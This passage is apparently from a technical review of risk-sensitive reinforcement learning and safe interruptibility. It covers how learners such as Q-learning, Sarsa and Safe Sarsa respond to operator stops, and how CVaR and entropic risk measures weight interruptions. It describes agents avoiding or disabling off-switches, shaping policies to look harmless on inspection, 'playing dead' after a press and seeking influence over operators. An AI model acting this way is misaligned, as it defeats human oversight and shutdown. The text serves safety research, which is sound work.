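# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and the incentive to avoid interruption

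## Episodes, interruptions and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most of its theory assumes that the agent maximises its average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, which is often what people want in medicine or finance. This change is relevant to an old question in AI safety, which is whether a learning agent that people sometimes stop will learn to prevent them from stopping it.

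A hypothetical warehouse robot earns one point for each box it shelves. An operator can press a button that stops it mid-shift. The robot can block the button, but blocking takes time, so it shelves a few fewer boxes. If training rewards a high average, the robot has a reason to block whenever stops would reduce its average boxes per shift by more than blocking does. Training could instead reward good results on the worst shifts. The shifts that the operator cuts short will probably be among the worst, so extra weight on bad outcomes seems bound to push the robot towards blocking, even where rewarding the average would not.

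That intuition leaves out how the stop enters the robot's training data, and the answer depends heavily on this. There appears to be no published theorem or experiment that combines a tail-focused objective (one that scores a policy by its worst results) with an off-switch that the agent can disable, so an answer has to draw on the separate literatures on interruption and risk.

### The learning problem

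At each time step the agent observes a *state*, such as the robot's position and load. It takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*, together with the next state. The environment's *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here a shift. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

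G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *value function* V(s) is the average return from state s onwards under a given policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

One way to estimate a Q-value is to wait for episodes to end and average the complete returns. Many algorithms do not wait. They *bootstrap*: after each step they move Q(s, a) a little way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′, and that estimate stands in for the rest of the episode. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ only in the estimate they plug in. With a step size η, the updates are:

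Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning instead uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa therefore learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random exploration, which is called *on-policy* learning. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one.

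A textbook exercise shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points if it falls, and one move in ten is random. With Q-learning, the agent learns to take the short path along the edge and occasionally falls off. Sarsa leads it to a longer path away from the edge, because Sarsa's estimates include the effects of the random moves. The theorems on safe interruptibility start from the similarity between such a random move and an operator taking over the controls.

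### Three ways to model a stop

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, treat an interruption as an *action override*, in which an imposed policy such as "stand still" temporarily replaces the agent's own. In state s, the interruption takes effect with probability p(s), and the executed action then comes from the imposed policy. Otherwise, it comes from the agent's policy. The dynamics and rewards do not change. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this by keeping the dynamics fixed and adding a separate function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. This function can represent a human override, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

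In Orseau and Armstrong's motivating example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a human then shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot treats those shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors, where it can avoid interruption without blocking a shutdown button.

The second model treats the stop as part of the dynamics, a transition to a terminal or frozen state. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test environment with a frozen state. An agent must cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. Its path runs through a tile that has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends, while it keeps losing a point per step. A button off the direct path disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic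 Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the return for an uninterrupted episode as 42 on the direct 8-step route and 38 on the 12-step detour through the button, so pressing the button lowers that return by 4 points.

Episodes last at most 100 steps, so a frozen agent gets a return of −100. Leaving the button alone then gives an average return of (42 − 100)/2 = −29, while pressing it gives a certain 38, so even a risk-neutral agent would favour pressing it. If the tile instead ended the episode at once, say on the fifth step, the interrupted return would be −5 and the average would be 18.5, which is still less than 38.

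A terminal state can also give the agent an incentive to seek interruption. If every remaining step has a negative reward and there is no reward for finishing, stopping early gives the agent a higher return. Leike and colleagues note that if shutdown means a return of zero, the agent can do better by either preventing or causing shutdown, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero.

A stop can also be modeled as a *penalty in the reward*. The operator's press subtracts points, and the dynamics need not change. The press can also add points. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, observe that an artificial reward at the moment of the press could offset what the agent loses. Physical buttons do not always fit a single model. The kill switch that Riedl and Harrison describe either freezes the machine, which fits the frozen state, or gives the operator manual control, which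 is closer to an action override.

### Termination and truncation

When a stop ends the recorded episode, the programmer has to decide what the learner should assume about the future that never happened. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for time limits. Some endings belong to the task: the robot falls over, and no more reward is available. That is true *termination*, and the learning target for the last step is the reward alone:

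target = r

Other endings exist only because the experimenter wanted to reset the simulation. That is *truncation*. The task would have gone on, so the target keeps the estimate of future value:

target = r + γV(s′)

The targets for termination and truncation can differ greatly. If the robot shelves one box per step, with a reward of 1 per box, γ = 0.9 and no natural end to the work, the value of continuing is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. When the operator stops the robot, the target for the last step is 1 if the training code records a termination, but 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 if it records a truncation, the same as it would have been without the stop.

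Pardo and colleagues found that the distinction matters in practice. When they kept the estimate of future reward at time limits, a simulated one-legged hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later reported significant improvements from the same treatment, especially on two simulated walkers that often reach the time limit.

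Neither work is about off-switches, but Pardo and colleagues extend their advice beyond time limits to "any other causes than the environmental ones", which includes an operator's stop if the designer regards it as external to the task. A bootstrapping learner with accurate estimates then loses no value at the stop and gains nothing by blocking the button. If the same stop is recorded as a termination, the step before it loses 9 points of value, which blocking the button would save. The robot, the button and the attitude to risk are the same in both cases. Later in this report, whether a learner avoids interruption depends on this choice, and on the choice between an override, a terminal or frozen state and a penalty, at least as much as on the risk measure.

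The truncation remedy uses a bootstrapped estimate in place of the rewards missing after an interruption, so it cannot be applied to methods that score each episode by its complete recorded return. Many measures of the worst episodes work this way. If the operator stops the shift after two boxes, they use the recorded return of 2.

### Measures of risk

Suppose the robot leaves the button alone for ten shifts, the operator cuts one of them short, and the undiscounted returns, sorted, are

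2, 30, 34, 38, 40, 40, 42, 44, 44, 46.

The mean is 36. A *risk-neutral* objective looks at that number and nothing else.

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest x such that the return is at most x with probability at least α. Here VaR is 2 at α = 0.1 and 40 at α = 0.5. VaR does not measure how bad the returns below the quantile are. If the stopped shift had ended on −100, as in the frozen gridworld, VaR at α = 0.5 would still be 40.

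*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the tail. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, define it as the average of VaR over all levels up to α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du

For ten equally likely returns, this is the average of the worst ones:

- At α = 0.5 it averages the worst five: (2 + 30 + 34 + 38 + 40)/5 = 28.8.
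- At α = 0.1 only the stopped shift counts, and CVaR is 2.

When α does not cover a whole number of returns, the formula counts a fraction of one of them. At α = 0.25 it counts the worst two shifts in full and half of the third-worst, which gives (2 + 30 + 17)/2.5 = 19.6. If the worst return were −100 instead of 2, CVaR at α = 0.5 would drop from 28.8 to 8.4. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) point out in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the *worst case*, the lowest return that can occur, as α shrinks towards zero.

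Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe CVaR in an equivalent way that is useful for thinking about interruption. CVaR is the ordinary mean after an imagined adversary has distorted the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary may multiply any outcome's probability by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. In the robot's list, the stopped shift has probability 0.1. At α = 0.5 the adversary can raise it to 0.2. At α = 0.1 the adversary can raise it to 1, so the policy gets the score it would get if the operator always pressed the button.

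The *entropic* risk measure has no cut-off. It counts every return, but gives low ones exponentially more weight:

Ent_β = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

Here E is the expectation. A larger β means more aversion to risk, and as β goes to zero the measure becomes the mean. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows that for small β the measure is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. On the ten shifts it is about 35.2 at β = 0.01, 22.9 at β = 0.1 and 4.3 at β = 1, and it approaches the worst case of 2 as β grows further. The meaning of a given β depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles CVaR, but under the entropic measure it also effectively doubles β.

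Sign conventions vary in this literature. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) treats positive β as risk-averse, as here, while Marthe and colleagues write the formula so that negative β is risk-averse. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define CVaR as a loss, which flips its sign.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz list two properties that CVaR and the entropic measure share. Both value a certain return at exactly its amount, and neither values an uncertain return above its mean. This affects schemes that compensate an agent for each stop. If pressing the button gives the robot the average of what it would have gone on to earn, a risk-neutral robot is indifferent to being stopped. A risk-averse robot receives a certain return in place of an uncertain one with the same mean, so it can prefer the stop and have a reason to seek it. Compensation that makes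 a risk-neutral agent indifferent therefore may not do the same for a risk-averse one, although this is a deduction from the definitions and not a published finding.

A *static* risk objective applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode, so the optimal policy may depend on how much reward has already been collected. A *nested* risk objective applies the measure at every step, inside the recursion for values. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) uses this approach. Nested objectives are easier to compute, but maximising nested CVaR does not in general maximise the CVaR of the return.

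## Theorems on interruption for learners that maximise expected return

The published theorems on interruption use the action-override model and assume a learner that maximises its mean return. They show that some standard algorithms learn to avoid interruptions and that others, trained in the same environment, do not. For the two textbook algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, the difference comes from one term in the update rule.

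### The definition of safe interruptibility

The robot that people carry in from the rain learns to stay indoors because the shutdowns reach it through the environment. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by placing the interruption inside the agent. Their *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- The *initiation function* I gives a number between 0 and 1 for each situation. It might be 1 when the robot is on the verge of a cliff, or when an operator has sent a stop signal, and 0 otherwise.
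- The *interruption policy* π_INT supplies the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff.
- The sequence θ₁, θ₂, … puts a cap on the probability of interruption at each time step.

If only the current state matters, the probability that the agent executes action a in state s at time t is

INT_θ(π)(a | s) = θₜ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a | s)

where π is the agent's own policy.

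θ is the chance that the agent complies once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it, so θ = 0.9 describes a robot that disregards one press in ten. Learning requires the robot to disregard some presses. If an operator always pulls the robot back from the loading dock and the robot always complies, it never finds out what its actions there lead to, and its estimates for them stay wrong. Because it is also unacceptable for a robot to disregard presses forever, the definition requires θ to approach 1 over time, but slowly enough that the agent still tries everything.

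The informal aim is that, however often people have interrupted the agent, it comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. To make this precise, let hₜ be the history up to time t, with all the interruptions that occurred in it. Suppose the interruptions now stop, and compare the value of continuing with the agent's policy π to the value of continuing with the optimal policy π*. The policy π is *strongly* safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ approaching 1 for which

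V^π*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0

with probability 1. It is *weakly* safely interruptible if the gap only has to vanish on average over time.

The benchmark is the best policy for the uninterrupted task, so an agent can fail the test even if it earns as much as possible given the interruptions, and can pass even if it repeatedly triggers them. The definition also covers only part of what people want from a controllable system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group with which Armstrong was affiliated, announced the work in *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), which describes interruptibility as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader property of helping operators correct, improve or replace the agent. An agent that is merely indifferent to interruption does not help its operators do this.

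### A two-state counterexample

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to prove that maximising reward under interruption can conflict with safe interruptibility. The agent starts in state s₁ with a discount factor of 0.5. Action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. Action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s₂, where a gives 1 again and b gives 0. Interruptions occur only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b with probability θ.

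Without interruptions the best plan is to take a every time, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in s₁ is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Now let θ be at least 0.5. The plan of always choosing a is then worth at most

1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75

This bound is generous, because it counts only the first possible interruption and assumes full reward afterwards. Even so, 1.75 is less than 1.8, so a reward maximiser stays in s₁, where no interruption can happen. If the interruptions then stopped for good, it would still collect 1.8 where 2 was available. This gap of 0.2 would persist, so the policy is not even weakly safely interruptible.

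For a general θ the same bound is 2 − θ/2, which drops below 1.8 once θ exceeds 0.4. Since θ has to approach 1, every permitted schedule ends up in the range where staying away yields more reward. In this example, which has no button to block, the agent avoids interruption by staying out of the place where it happens, and gives up only 0.1 of reward per step.

A policy that is already optimal for the uninterrupted task passes the test trivially. An engineer could therefore train the agent without interruptions and add the override afterwards. The difficulty arises when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

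### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

The same two states show what each algorithm learns from an interruption. Suppose the agent has learned the correct values for the uninterrupted task, so that each state is worth 2. In s₂, action a is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In s₁, action a is worth 2 and b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The agent takes a in s₁, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in s₂, where the interruption forces it to take b.

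With Q-learning, the target for the step from s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × max(2, 1) = 2. The maximum comes from the table of estimates, so the forced action has no effect on it. The forced action does update the entry for "b in s₂", with a correct target of 1. The agent learns what b does but not that arriving in s₂ makes b more likely, and it keeps choosing a.

Sarsa's target uses the action that the agent executes next. After an interruption the target for the step from s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and otherwise it is 2. With θ = 0.5 the average is 1.75, below the 1.9 for b, so the agent switches to b. Once it has settled in s₁, the estimate for b falls to 1.8, which is still more than a can reach. In general, Sarsa under interruption converges to the solution of

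Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_s′ [ θ I(s′) E_{a′∼π_INT} Q(s′, a′) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The term with π_INT lowers the value of present actions to account for reward lost to future interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa converges to these values and use the two-state example to show that Sarsa is not safely interruptible.

Their repair, Safe Sarsa, changes only how a′ is chosen. The algorithm draws a′ from the agent's own policy at s′, even if an interruption makes the agent do something else. In the example, it would draw action a nearly every time, giving a target of 2. The agent does not need to detect whether an interruption occurred, because it makes the same kind of draw at every step. Safe Sarsa converges to the same values as Sarsa without interruptions.

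The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy becomes greedy in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that achieve this. On the n-th visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability ε = c/√n, and θ is 1 − c′/√n, for constants c and c′ between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent explores and is not interrupted is then at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank in proportion to 1/n, this probability would shrink in proportion to 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the agent might stop trying some actions.

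With c′ = 1, this schedule reaches θ = 0.9 on the hundredth visit to a state and 0.99 on the ten-thousandth. A second schedule, θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends only on the time step. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, it takes about 22,000 steps to reach 0.9 and roughly 10⁴³ to reach 0.99. *Enter the Matrix* objects that designers have to find the schedule by experiment. This is a little unfair, since the formulas are explicit and only the constants are left to choose. The slow growth of θ seems a better complaint, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can grow faster without losing the guarantee.

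### A universal agent

Some writers had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Q-learning and Sarsa need small, well-behaved environments, so results about them are of little help in assessing this argument. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also consider an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer program could generate.

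The best-known ideal agent that maximises expected return is AIXI, which plans optimally over all computable environments, weighted by a prior that favours simple ones. "Safely Interruptible Agents" uses a different agent, designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, because without extra exploration AIXI may never become optimal even when nobody interrupts it. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. From time to time it takes random actions for about log t steps, where t is the current time step.

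Orseau and Armstrong make these exploratory stretches more frequent, so that one begins at time t with probability of order 1/√t rather than 1/t. They can then let θ grow as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). They must also prove that the agent doesn't settle on a wrong model that reduces its reward. Some fixed number k of actions would refute any such model, so the agent needs an exploratory stretch with k uninterrupted steps. The chance of avoiding interruption k times in a row is about (1/log t)^k, which shrinks more slowly than any negative power of t. Infinitely many exploratory stretches therefore include k uninterrupted steps, and one of them eventually refutes the model. The agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense, but only in deterministic environments, and no computer can run it.

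This is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently capable reward learner must resist interruption, but it is less clear how reassuring it should be. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, analyse a related universal agent that hands control to a trusted mentor at random times and whenever its predicted value falls too low. The rest of the time, it acts as if it would never hand over control. They point out a gap in designs where the agent reasons as though its shutdown button did nothing. Such an agent has no reason to guard the button, but it may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It may then conclude that it should "play dead" after a press. The agent would then expect a press to reduce its return, and may seek influence over its operators to avoid that loss.

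The override is still outside the environment in this scenario, but the operators' reaction to it is inside, so the agent can learn about that reaction. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because the trigger is internal. They concede that the agent might build a successor without the override, which a mentor could be unable to prevent.

### The objective that an algorithm solves

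Leike and colleagues argue that off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, are safely interruptible because what they learn does not depend on the policy that generates their data. They argue that on-policy algorithms, such as Sarsa and policy gradients, are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Langlois and Everitt reject this rule and explain the results by the equation that each algorithm solves in the limit.

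The *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process* generalises the override model. In it, P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the algorithm produces policy π. This π is the *virtual policy*, and the resulting distribution of executed actions is the *empirical policy*. The interruption scheme is a special case, because P_A can depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might inspect a robot's neural network and let the robot proceed only if the network looks acceptable.

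This generality allows two kinds of evasion. An agent may steer towards states with fewer overrides, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off-switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call the motive for this an *adversarial state incentive*. An agent may also shape its policy to avoid triggering the override, for example by looking harmless on inspection. They call the motive for this an *adversarial policy incentive*.

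In an ordinary decision process the standard objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to optimal policies. Once something modifies the actions, they come apart:

- *Reward maximisation* selects the policy with the highest average return in the environment as it is, overrides included. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and favour those with high total reward, work this way. The solution is optimal for the modified process, so it takes every kind of override into account.
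- *Bellman optimality* is the equation behind Q-learning, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E max_a′ Q(s′, a′). P_A does not appear in it. Its solutions are therefore exactly the optimal values and policies of the process without overrides, even if P_A depends on the policy in complicated ways.
- *Virtual policy value* replaces the maximum with an action drawn from the virtual policy, as in Safe Sarsa. P_A drops out again, and the solution is the same as for Bellman optimality.
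- *Empirical policy value* uses the action that the agent executes, as in ordinary Sarsa. The values then include future overrides, but the agent picks its present action as though that action were sure to go through.

The incentives follow from the equations:

| Objective | Example | Incentive to steer towards states with fewer overrides | Incentive to shape the policy to avoid triggering an override |
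|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

The empirical objective may also have no solution. In a counterexample by Langlois and Everitt, the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent chooses among three actions. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the override substitutes action 2. If the policy never picks action 3, that action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to it. If the policy always picks action 3, the override applies at the next choice and the action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch away. Randomising among the actions does not help, because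 action 3 is worth more than 2 whenever the policy picks it with probability below 1. So no policy is a best response to its own action values. When a solution exists, Empirical Sarsa converges to it.

Virtual Sarsa is the main evidence against the on-policy rule, because Langlois and Everitt class it as on-policy and it converges to the same values as Q-learning. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Virtual Sarsa learns the value of the agent's own policy from data generated by a different policy, the one with overrides, and many people would call that off-policy. The account based on objectives is still better, since it also distinguishes evolution strategies from Empirical Sarsa. Both are on-policy under either definition, but only evolution strategies give the agent a reason to fool an inspector. Langlois and Everitt's results in small gridworlds are consistent with these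 predictions.

A learner that ignores overrides can lose reward. If a robot can damage its own motors, and the designer models the damage as a change to the executed actions, Q-learning will not teach the robot to avoid the damage. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the framework as a causal diagram, notes that ignoring what one knows about the override mechanism is in general suboptimal. In the two-state example, the value of always choosing a falls to 1.5 or less as θ approaches 1, yet a Q-learner keeps choosing a, while a Sarsa learner collects 1.8.

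### Several learners at once

A group of agents may not be safely interruptible even if every agent in it uses a safely interruptible algorithm. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car learns to tailgate, accepting a small penalty for being too close, because this keeps Adam from braking. It learns this from the interruptions of Adam's car, even though nobody has ever interrupted Bob's car.

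The original definition is unsuitable here because it compares the agent with an optimal policy, and what is optimal for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* in terms of the learning process. The agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often for some θ that approaches 1, and the probability distribution of the next Q-values, given the current Q-values, state and actions, must not depend on θ. An update rule meets this second condition for a single agent if neither the rule nor the data it uses depends on θ once the state, action and Q-values are fixed. Q-learning meets it, but Sarsa does not because its data include the next executed action.

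For groups, such an update rule is sufficient if every agent sees the actions of all the others and learns values for joint actions, but not if each agent sees only its own action. The proof uses a game in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. Suppose B prefers 1, explores at rate ε and is interrupted with probability θ. When A plays 0, it gets the reward only if B is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.1, this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% at θ = 0.9, so what A learns about its own action depends on how often people interrupt B.

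El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the property by signalling to every agent when any agent in the group has been interrupted, and discarding the data from those steps. In general, discarding data can mislead learners. If interruptions happened only when an agent reached one particular state, deleting those steps would teach the agents that they cannot reach it. The method works under the override model because the chance of an interruption depends on the situation and not on the action's outcome, so the remaining data reflect the true dynamics.

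### What the proofs assume

All of these results place the override outside the environment, so it doesn't change the dynamics or rewards. The Q-learning proofs need this because the update target contains the reward and the next state. Leike and colleagues note that the proposed solution relies on overriding the agent's action rather than forcing the agent to stay in the same state.

The theorems do not cover interruptions that end the episode, and these can lead a Q-learner to avoid the state where they occur. Suppose that in s₂ of the two-state example, the operator ends the episode half the time, with no reward, whatever the agent chooses. Action a in s₂ is then worth at most (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so going to s₂ is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A Q-learner therefore stays in s₁, which is worth 1.8, just as a Sarsa learner would.

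Every result about what a learner ends up doing depends on exploration. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and the Sarsa variants require infinitely many trials of each action in each state, and El Mhamdi and colleagues build the same requirement into their definition. The universal agent instead needs infinitely many uninterrupted stretches of exploration. Langlois and Everitt's propositions about the four objectives require no exploration, because they describe solutions to equations, not how an algorithm finds them. In their more general setting, occasional random actions do not guarantee enough exploration, because a filter that always blocks an action prevents the agent from observing its result. For Q-learning and Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, an assumption that permanent shutdown violates.

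Except for the result on the universal agent, the convergence results apply to tabular learners, which keep a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network shares its parameters among states, so extra data from the states that interruptions push the agent into can distort its estimates for other states. El Mhamdi and colleagues raise this worry and leave networks to future work. The tabular proofs also assume that the agent sees the full state. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the Modified-Action framework to simulated drones that see only part of their surroundings and rely on a memory of past observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating on observations produced by someone else's manoeuvres, and the drones collide more often after they regain control.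 A redesigned memory reduced those collisions by 74% compared with the standard network. The theorems concern what an agent learns from interruptions and do not guarantee that it will perform well after regaining control.

The proofs also do not cover some widely used algorithms. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on one small problem and found that it behaved differently from all the algorithms they had analysed. They left a precise account to future work. This is a large gap because many current systems are trained with policy gradients.

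Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. If people stop a robot for an hour at 2 a.m. every day, Orseau and Armstrong want it to accept the stop and also to leave its work in good order beforehand. An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come has no reason to prepare for one, and they suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Every result in this section concerns expected return. The definition of safe interruptibility compares expected values, and the four objectives of Langlois and Everitt all contain expectations. Dynamic safe interruptibility comes closest to an exception because its condition on the updates does not involve optimality, but the Q-values in those updates are still estimates of a mean. None of the proofs covers a learner that ranks policies by their worst returns, so whether the results hold for such a learner has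 to be worked out separately.

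## What the theory of tail-focused objectives implies about interruption

A tail-focused learner can ignore overrides as Q-learning does only if its objective allows an update that uses the best next value. Nested objectives allow this update, but CVaR of the whole return does not unless the state includes extra information. The conclusions about interruption that follow are derived from the theory of risk measures and are not published findings.

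### Why CVaR has no ordinary Bellman equation

The average return from a state is the average of the average returns from its possible next states. The best action from a state therefore doesn't depend on what happened earlier, which makes a Bellman equation possible. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this principle fails for CVaR, whether one minimises or maximises it.

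Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a small example. An agent leaves state A. With probability 0.9 the episode ends with a return of 2, and otherwise the agent arrives in state B. There, going right gives 0 for certain, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are the ones that pass through B. A plan to go right in B has a CVaR of 0, and a plan to go left has a CVaR of

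(0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7

At A, the agent should plan to go left in B. But if it applies α = 0.1 afresh when it arrives in B, going left is worth −2 and going right is worth 0, so it abandons the plan. Gagne and Dayan call reapplying α this way the *fixed* approach, because α is the same in every state. An agent with a static objective, which they call *precommitted* CVaR, sticks to the plan.

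A nested objective also avoids such reversals, by computing the value of A from the risk-adjusted values of the states that follow it. Bäuerle and Glauner cite a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that repeat a static measure at every step. A designer who wants the CVaR of the whole return therefore has to give the agent some memory of what has happened.

### A running target

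The remedy starts from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which yields VaR and CVaR together. For returns it is

CVaR_α(G) = max_b { b − (1/α) E[(b − G)⁺] }

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number b acts as a target, and (b − G)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of it. The best b is the VaR at level α. For the ten shifts with returns from 2 to 46, the VaR at α = 0.5 is 40. Four shifts fall short of it, by 38, 10, 6 and 2, so the average shortfall is 5.6 and the CVaR is 40 − 5.6/0.5 = 28.8, as before.

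For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise an expected shortfall, and expectations do have Bellman equations. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (another name for CVaR), prove that the agent needs to know only one thing about the past, which is how much of the target remains. They add this number to the state. After a reward r, the remaining target changes from b to (b − r)/γ. Without discounting, the equation given by Wang, Kallus and Sun is

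V(s, b) = min_a E[V(s′, b − r)]

with V = b⁺ at the end of the episode. The agent solves this for all b and starts with the target that maximises b − V(s, b)/α. The resulting policy is optimal even among policies that remember everything.

This takes a lot of computation, because b is continuous and the best starting target can be hard to find. Bäuerle and Ott do it for a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, each with an 80% chance of winning. A risk-neutral gambler bets everything each time and ends with either 160 units or nothing, whereas at α = 0.025 the best policy is never to bet.

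### The imagined adversary

CVaR is also the mean return after an adversary has made bad outcomes up to 1/α times as likely. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) show that the adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of its multipliers along any path must not exceed 1/α. If it makes one step 1/α times as likely, it cannot make later steps on that path any more likely. Under a nested objective, the limit of 1/α applies to each step separately. Chow and colleagues call this very conservative, because the worst can then happen at every step.

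Static and nested objectives can give very different weights to the same chance of interruption. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of walking over to the robot, then a 10% chance of reaching for the button, and then a 10% chance of pressing it. At α = 0.1, a static objective treats the overall 0.1% probability of a stop as at most 1%. A nested objective raises each of the three probabilities to 1, so it treats the stop as certain. Gagne and Dayan describe a similar case, in which a chain of 10% steps from state B leads to a loss of 5 with probability 0.001. At α = 0.1, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 at the start to avoid this risk, while the other two kinds of agent hardly react to it.

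Nested objectives are not always more cautious, however. Suppose instead that the operator has a 1% chance of ending the shift at each of ten steps, and that every stopped shift has a lower return than a finished one. The overall probability of a stop is 9.6%. At α = 0.1, the static adversary can raise this to 96%, but the nested adversary can raise it only to 65%, because it can raise the 1% at each step only to 10%. So a nested objective exaggerates the probability of stops that follow a chain of unlikely events, whereas a static one can give more weight to a small risk that recurs throughout the episode.

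### A flaw in some published algorithms

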